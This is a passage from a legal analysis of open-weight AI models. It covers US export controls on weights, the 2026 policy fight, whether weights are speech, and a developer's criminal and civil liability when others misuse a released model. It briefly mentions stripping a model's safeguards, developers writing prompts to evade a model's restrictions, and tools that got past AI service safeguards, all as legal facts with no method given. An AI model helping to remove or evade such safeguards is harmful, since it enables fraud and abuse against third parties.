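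Accounts differ on whether this rule was rescinded. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it as soon as he returned to office, and the Harvard essay says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls the control "currently not enforced". The last two are more accurate. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that its officials would not enforce it in the meantime. An agency has to publish a notice in the Federal Register to repeal a regulation, and the Harvard essay cites only the press release. The weights rule was therefore still part of the regulations in mid-2026, but BIS was not applying it.

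BIS could in principle start enforcing the rule again without writing a new one. This would change very little for people who publish weights, because of the exemption.

### The argument over open models, July to December 2026

In August 2025 the Trump administration firmly supported open models. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said that America should offer the best open models for the world to build on, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official US Should Export Not Ban OpenWeight AI Models* (2025). The administration's attitude changed in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. One independent index ranked the model third in the world. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and placement on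 the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) expected both the American and Chinese governments to restrict open models, since China was reportedly considering export limits. The security case for restriction is serious. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and anyone can quickly strip out an open model's safeguards. Theft is a much weaker reason to restrict weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) pointed out that, by the American government's own account, the misconduct involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology but would not stop Americans from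 downloading Kimi K3.

Most of the industry opposed limits. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, organised an open letter defending them. Masnick (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late and Anthropic had not signed by the end of July. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers in December to preserve access to open models.

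The administration had meanwhile set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models under the executive order of 2 June, but it did not publish the framework, so researchers cannot look up whether the review applies to them. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that open-weight models are apparently exempt. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the review covered as an open question.

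MacCarthy argues that the review should cover open models and that the government should ban those that fail. Critics reply that a ban would be useless because copies spread around the world within minutes, but he answers that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies like Amazon, and a US ban could reach both. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Such a ban would probably keep ordinary companies away from a dangerous model. It would do less about a capable criminal with his own computers, or about servers abroad, as MacCarthy concedes.

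### Penalties and wilfulness

Under the 2018 Act, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum prison term that Zimmermann faced. The same penalties apply to anyone who wilfully attempts or conspires to break the rules, or who aids and abets a violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties of more than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher, usually without proving a guilty state of mind. It can bar a person from exporting as well.

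To prove wilfulness, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which is hard when the rule is complicated or secret. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the conviction of Doni Pulungan, who had tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia, because prosecutors had not shown that he knew the scopes needed an export licence. The government had classified the scopes as military equipment without publishing the decision, and the judges harshly criticised this.

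An "is informed" letter gives prosecutors evidence that its recipient knew of the restriction. If an Anthropic engineer had read the June letter and then restored a Canadian friend's access to Fable, he could hardly have claimed ignorance, though he could still have argued that using Fable was not an export. The letter applied only to Anthropic, so it imposed no duty on researchers at other laboratories.

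### Whether weights are speech

If the government restricted the publication of weights, the publisher's main defence would probably be the First Amendment. Courts have held in *Junger*, *Corley* and other cases that source code is speech, but no appeals court has ruled on weights.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights are not speech. The judges in the PGP-era cases protected source code because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand by looking at them, and people publish them mainly so that computers can run them. He anticipates the objection that weights teach people about the model, and takes his answer from Orin Kerr, the law professor who doubted the government's case against Hutchins. Taking a padlock apart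 is the best way to learn how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, the First Amendment would protect everything.

Rozenshtein concedes that people may have a right to use a model, much as they have a right to play a video game, but argues that most can do so online without having the weights. He also concedes that someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, in which case courts would apply the lenient test from *O'Brien*.

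*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the strongest case for protecting model weights as speech. It distinguishes the weights from the algorithms that use them, which are instructions that the government can regulate fairly easily. The weights are data that encode an enormous collection of human writing, which the developers selected and weighted. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive, even when done at huge scale with algorithms. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on transcripts from its liberal rival MSNBC, and China vets its companies' models because the weights can carry political views.

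Paradis also has a good answer to the objection that people can't read model weights. Nobody can read the pits on a music CD either, yet a law against selling certain songs on CD would plainly restrict speech. In his view, a law that directly limits the publication of language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly drawn rule. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) extends the argument about editorial choice to the goals and guardrails that developers give their models.

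The comparison with a CD is imperfect because a CD plays the songs that musicians recorded, while a model writes whatever its user asks for, including things its developers never thought of. Even if Paradis is right that weights are speech, he may be wrong that strict scrutiny applies. Courts apply it mainly when the government objects to what somebody expresses, as it would if it banned models for the opinions in their output. A ban on models that can break into power stations targets what the models do, and in *Corley* the court applied a more lenient test for that reason, and the government won.

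Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, have a narrower argument. They do examine weights, and publishing a model is often the only way to let others check a finding about it. For them, weights serve some of the purpose that source code served for cryptographers in *Bernstein*. Kerr's padlock analogy is still a strong reply, because a locksmith could make the same argument about locks. But a researcher who publishes a small model with a paper about it would be a much more sympathetic defendant than a company releasing a product.

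A licensing system could be unconstitutional even if the underlying restriction is not, because it requires permission before publication. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. If a court disagreed, they think it would probably treat limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which the government can impose if it builds in procedural safeguards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

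Like the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged, the June letter had no clear standards, deadlines or provision for court review. Mark and Scher want the government to restrict dangerous models, and they advise including safeguards so that the restrictions survive in court. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

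### The risk to a lone researcher

As of early December 2026, a researcher in the United States who trains a model, or fine-tunes someone else's open model, and posts the weights for anyone to download and share commits no export offence. She does not need a licence, and it makes no difference under these rules if foreigners download them, as they certainly will. The risks lie around the edges:

- She might send the weights privately to somebody in an embargoed country or on a blacklist before publishing them.
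- She might attach conditions that prevent the weights from counting as published.
- She might help a foreign military intelligence service run the model. The exclusion covers the weights but not her services, and a separate rule restricts what Americans may do for such customers.
- She might post weights that belong to her employer, which could be theft of trade secrets, as in Ding's case.

Reinstating the January 2025 rule on model weights would not create another case like Zimmermann's, because the rule exempts published weights. To create one, the Commerce Department would have to add a third exception to the exclusion of published material from export controls, for example for models above a certain computing threshold or with certain hacking abilities. It could follow the existing exceptions for encryption and gun files, and the 2018 Act lets it make such a change without public comment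 or a vote in Congress.

Under such a rule, a doctoral student who uploaded a listed model to Hugging Face without a licence could face up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors would be in a far better position than Keane was in 1996. If the rule stated that posting a file is an export, as the gun-file exception does, they would not have to persuade a court of that. They would still have to prove that the student knew the upload was unlawful, but a warning on the upload page or a message to a friend about needing a licence might be enough. People who posted models before the rule took effect could not be punished for the original upload, but leaving the files up or releasing a new version might be risky.

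Commerce could also try sending a letter like the one it sent Anthropic to a developer about to publish weights. Unpublished weights are subject to the rules, so BIS could require a licence to send them abroad. It is much less clear that BIS could stop the developer from publishing, since the exclusion applies as soon as the weights are public and does not require prior permission. No court has considered the question.

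Some people would welcome a test case. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes a June post in which Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, asked who outside the laboratories would have standing to argue that making and distributing advanced AI is protected expression. A researcher who faced a real threat of prosecution for posting her own model might qualify, and she would not have to break the rule first. Bernstein and Junger both sued before publishing, so they risked losing a lawsuit but not going to prison.

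## Criminal liability when a released model is misused

A researcher in the United States can post a model's weights without breaking export law. If a stranger then uses the model to commit a crime, prosecutors would probably have to prove complicity to hold the researcher responsible. Three Supreme Court rulings since 2023 suggest that a supplier does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will break the law. All three were civil cases, though, and a few criminal laws are much easier to break.

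### What makes a supplier an accomplice

In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, because ISIS had recruited and raised money on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, although it accepted for the appeal that the companies knew they were playing some part in what ISIS did. Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) gives the test as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had treated ISIS like any other user and done too little to remove its accounts, but the family could not identify any duty to remove them.

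The justices left open the possibility of liability when someone's help is so regular and deliberate that the helper shares responsibility for everything a criminal enterprise does. They took this from a 1983 case about Linda Hamilton, whose partner burgled houses for years while she kept his accounts and handled the money from the stolen goods. The court held her liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, although she had not known about it.

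Mexico made a similar argument against seven American gun manufacturers, claiming that they aided dealers who sold guns to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But an ordinary merchant who knows that a fraction of buyers will misuse his goods is not liable unless he also takes steps to promote the crime and "make it his own".

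Mexico had also complained that the companies did not design tamper-proof serial numbers. No law required them to, and Kagan held that omitting this feature did not make them accomplices. A developer whose safeguards are easy to remove could make a similar argument. Mexico's complaint about military-style rifles failed because many law-abiding people buy them too.

Kagan contrasted the gun manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is about 300 times as much morphine per year. It gave him discounts on his biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a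 supplier. The Supreme Court upheld the company's criminal conviction in 1943.

The U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which Roman Storm's lawyers cited, protects suppliers even more. Over about two years, a firm working for music companies sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices of piracy on its customers' connections. In that time Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, and an appeals court agreed that Cox was liable for its customers' piracy. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Seven justices held that a supplier is liable only if it intended the piracy, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the supplier actively encouraged piracy or sold a service with no substantial or commercially significant lawful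 use.

### From civil cases to criminal ones

None of these rulings binds a judge in a criminal trial, but the reasoning in the ISIS and gun cases should carry over well. The justices took much of it from criminal cases, including *Direct Sales* and *Rosemond*. A judge would also need a good reason to make a supplier easier to convict than to hold liable in a civil suit.

*Cox* is less useful to a criminal defendant. The majority was reluctant to extend liability partly because the Copyright Act does not mention people who help others infringe, whereas federal criminal law has an aiding-and-abetting statute. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, applied ordinary aiding-and-abetting principles, so her opinion is probably the better guide to a criminal case. She would sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, a court could find that someone who hands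 over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, meant to aid the shooting even if they hoped it would not happen. Cox was not liable on this approach because the notices it received identified a connection but not the person using it. A developer who knows exactly which user is running a scam could not make that argument.

Two criminal prosecutions that Just Security compares in its guide for lawyers support this reading. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, gave advertisers help that only lawbreakers needed, editing prostitution ads to remove explicit wording and coaching advertisers on how to get past the site's own rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx gave online pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and kept delivering their parcels after officials warned it that the pharmacies were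 illegal. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial, after the judge had expressed doubt that they could prove intent.

The guide also discusses whether a developer could be directly liable for recklessness, which is possible only for crimes such as homicide that do not require intent, and so not for fraud. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, but the jury acquitted the company. A California jury convicted a woman of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour, but the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other animals about 30 times before. A model's developer would probably have to ignore equally specific warnings to be liable.

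### Terrorist groups and bomb-making

Some criminal laws apply even if the helper does not want the crime to succeed. One makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support", including training, services or expert advice, to a foreign group on the US terrorist list. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that this ban covered even teaching such a group to settle disputes peacefully. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* contrasts that broad reading with the ISIS ruling.

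Publishing a model's weights for everyone probably doesn't count as supporting a particular group, because the ban covers only work done for a group or in coordination with it. But someone who fine-tuned a model at a listed group's request would have almost no defence, whatever she hoped the group would do with it.

Congress passed a separate law on weapons instructions in 1999. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a person may not teach others to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distribute information about this, in either of these situations:

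- She intends people to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- She gives it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years, and a person can be convicted even if nobody builds anything. Chemistry textbooks remain legal because the offense depends on the defendant's state of mind. The Justice Department had advised Congress in 1997 that a wider ban on publishing such information would probably violate the First Amendment.

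Prosecutors have charged people for sharing bomb-making instructions online. Sherman Austin, a young anarchist from California, pleaded guilty over a guide on his website that he said somebody else had written, and was sentenced to a year in prison in 2003. Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas, was sentenced to 30 months in 2020 for giving instructions to people online, including an undercover agent.

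No court has decided whether a model's weights count as information about making a weapon. The wording fits a general model with some knowledge of chemistry badly, but it fits a model trained on weapons manuals much better. In either case, a researcher who publishes a model for study lacks the intent that the first situation requires. She faces more legal risk in the second. If a man tells her that he wants to blow up a courthouse and she sends him her model with advice on how to question it, prosecutors need only prove that she knew his plan. For bombs, the statute thus settles the question that *Rosemond* left open about the gun-shop owner who knows how a buyer will use a gun but does not care.

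### Laws against making particular models

Britain has gone further and banned models themselves. People had been fine-tuning ordinary image generators on abuse images or on photographs of a particular child, and selling the results. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, investigators at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found a webpage linking to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. Making the pictures was already a crime, but making or keeping the model was not.

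The new offence, which was still not in force in late August 2026, would not require prosecutors to prove that anybody had produced an image. It also covers things made or adapted to help people create abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines "thing" to include a program, a service and information in electronic form, which would certainly cover model weights. A person accused of making or adapting such a thing cannot use the defence that they did not know what it was. A court would probably still look for some intent from the maker, because English judges presume that serious crimes have a mental element, and the words "for use for" imply a purpose.

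The developer of a general image model is therefore fairly safe, even if she knows that offenders adapt it. Someone who removes the filters from a general model is less clearly safe. She has made abuse images easier to create, but whether she adapted the model *for* that use depends on why she removed the filters and what else people use the model for.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and an offender sentenced to 12 months or more also goes on the sex offenders' register. The offence also covers acts by British people and companies abroad. If a company commits the offence, a director who agreed to it is also guilty. A website that stores models for its users, as Hugging Face does, is not liable if it did not know what a model was and removed it promptly after finding out.

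Authorised testers have their own defence, but the government decides who is authorised. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister told the Lords that the government would authorise particular people to test, under strict conditions. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the power would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. According to a government memorandum on the UK Parliament website, an authorised tester who breaks the conditions might face a separate offence punishable only by a fine. Testers without authorisation have only the general defence of preventing or investigating crime.

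Another British offence already appears to be in force. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers making or supplying "purported intimate image generators", tools that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The law firm DWF's summary, *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force*, includes image generators among the offences that have begun, and the Home Office gave police guidance in October in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Someone in England who adapts an open model for this purpose and shares it could therefore face a charge over the model alone.

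Other places are adopting or considering similar laws. Tennessee made it a felony in 2025 to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated child abuse material. The European Parliament voted that June to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted mainly for child sexual abuse, but that vote alone did not make law. IWF (2026) was still urging the EU to act after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

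All these laws cover a narrow purpose that almost nobody defends, and none bans a model because it could help with fraud or hacking.

### State AI laws and civil claims

The best-known American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025), do not make it a crime to release a model that others misuse. They require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and their penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's penalties are up to $1 million per violation, and New York's are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states the attorney general collects these penalties through a civil case.

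SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In theory this can include an individual, but in practice no individual could afford the training. The law matters more to individuals as a protection, because it prohibits developers from punishing employees with certain safety duties for reporting a serious danger.

Civil liability is a more realistic worry than these laws for someone who gives a model away. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, law professor Bryan Choi (2026) argues that developers who release code or weights for free must still take reasonable care. He compares the assumption that open releases are immune with charitable immunity, an old rule that protected charities from lawsuits. Courts have since discredited that rule, so a hospital that treats the poor for free must still treat them carefully.

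The Supreme Court's rulings on suppliers do not answer this argument, because negligence does not require intent to help a criminal. Mexico had to allege complicity because a special statute blocked negligence claims against gun manufacturers, but Congress has passed no such statute for AI developers. A victim would still have trouble proving that the harm depended on a particular model when the criminal had many alternatives. Fraud victims would face a further problem, since American courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial losses against someone with whom the victim had no dealings. Choi's argument therefore poses the greatest legal risk to developers whose models contribute to physical injuries.

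Another question is what counts as reasonable care in releasing a model that cannot be recalled. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that well-meaning users sometimes weaken an open model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it. It also notes that licence terms are hard to enforce, citing reports that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. In a civil case, such terms would be weak evidence of reasonable care, and careful testing before release would probably be better.

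### Prosecutions involving AI models

Prosecutors have mostly charged people for what they did with a model. In 2024 a judge in Bolton, England, sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. In the United States, the charges against Steven Anderegg likewise concern images he allegedly made, not the software. There is little precedent for charging a developer, so the Just Security guide relies on cases about cars, dogs and parcels.

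One case from China comes closer. In 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, one for four years and the other for 18 months. They had built the app on an existing language model and written instructions to get past its restrictions. They appealed. Like Storm, they ran a paid service, so the case is of little help in predicting how courts would treat someone who only publishes weights.

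American companies have also sued people who sell ways around AI safeguards. In early 2025, Microsoft named four developers in a lawsuit over tools that used stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and produce prohibited images. Unlike someone who modifies their own copy of an open model, those defendants allegedly broke into accounts.

### One release and one fraud

Suppose that Ruth, a doctoral student in Chicago, trains a language model and publishes the weights. She studies how refusals work inside a model, so a few months later she publishes a second version that no longer refuses harmful requests. Cole, whom she has never heard of, downloads the second version, uses it to write thousands of messages that seem to come from banks, and takes $200,000 from people who reply.

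Ruth is not directly liable for the fraud. She deceived nobody and did not plan to.

Complicity is the only serious possibility under American law, and prosecutors would struggle to prove it. Ruth helped Cole, but she did not intend to help anyone commit fraud. The prosecutors' best argument is that she removed the safeguards, which is an act rather than an omission, so the second version is harder to defend than the first. Just Security lists deliberately configuring a model to bypass its safety filters as possible evidence of intent. But safeguards also block lawful requests from novelists, security testers and researchers like Ruth, and she offered the model to everyone on the same terms. Under the gun ruling, that should protect her.

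She has not committed a tool offence in the United States, because no federal law bans making software that could help with fraud. She has not committed a licensing offence either, because the export rules do not cover published weights.

A single change in the facts can alter the answer:

If Ruth posts the second version on a forum for fraudsters and boasts that it writes messages that banks' filters miss, prosecutors have evidence that she wanted people like Cole to use it. Huddleston did something similar when he sold on a hacking forum, and Ruth's post also fits the Supreme Court's description of a supplier who promotes the crime. If Cole downloads the model because of that post, she is probably an accomplice to his fraud.

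**Whether she charges.** Charging $20 per download does not by itself change whether she is liable, since gun manufacturers and FedEx also made money from criminal customers. Taking a share of Cole's profits would, because it gives her a stake in each fraud. She could also be guilty of money laundering, a separate crime, if she knowingly deposited more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds, even if she had no part in the crime that produced them.

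**When she learns of a victim.** A month later, a victim's daughter emails Ruth copies of the messages and Cole's username. Learning about the fraud afterwards does not make Ruth an accomplice to it. She could probably leave the weights online without becoming an accomplice to the next one, because the Supreme Court found no general duty to cut off a criminal user, although taking them down would make her look better to a jury. Cole then writes to her, complaining that the model crashes when he sends messages in bulk, and she fixes it for him. Because she knew who he was and what he was doing when she personally helped him, a jury could readily infer that she intended the later frauds.

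The difficult case is between those two. If Ruth releases a general update, knowing that Cole will download it too, she resembles the gun seller in the *Rosemond* footnote. Kagan's opinion favours her because she is not giving Cole special treatment. Sotomayor's reasoning favours the prosecutors if Ruth is virtually certain that he will use the update to defraud people. A prosecutor might pick this as a test case, but he would have a much better chance with the bug fix.

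**Whether she runs the model herself.** If Cole uses the model through Ruth's website instead of downloading it, she can see his requests and block him. Continuing to serve him is not automatically a crime, as the Cox case shows. But her logs may prove that she knew what he was doing, and each feature she adds for him is another act of help. She would also lose the argument that she had no control, as the Tornado Cash developers did with their website.

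Ruth's liability also depends on where she lives. In Britain, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. Ruth's second version meets neither condition, so she would still be safe. A model that is good at breaking into computers would be riskier because section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers data as well as programs. If a British researcher wrote in her paper that criminals would probably use her unfiltered hacking model, that statement would be much of the evidence against her.

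If Japanese courts applied the Winny test to fraud, Ruth could become an accomplice by releasing an update when she knew that more than an exceptional few of her users were, like Cole, using the model to defraud people. She could be liable even if she never advertised to them or took their money.
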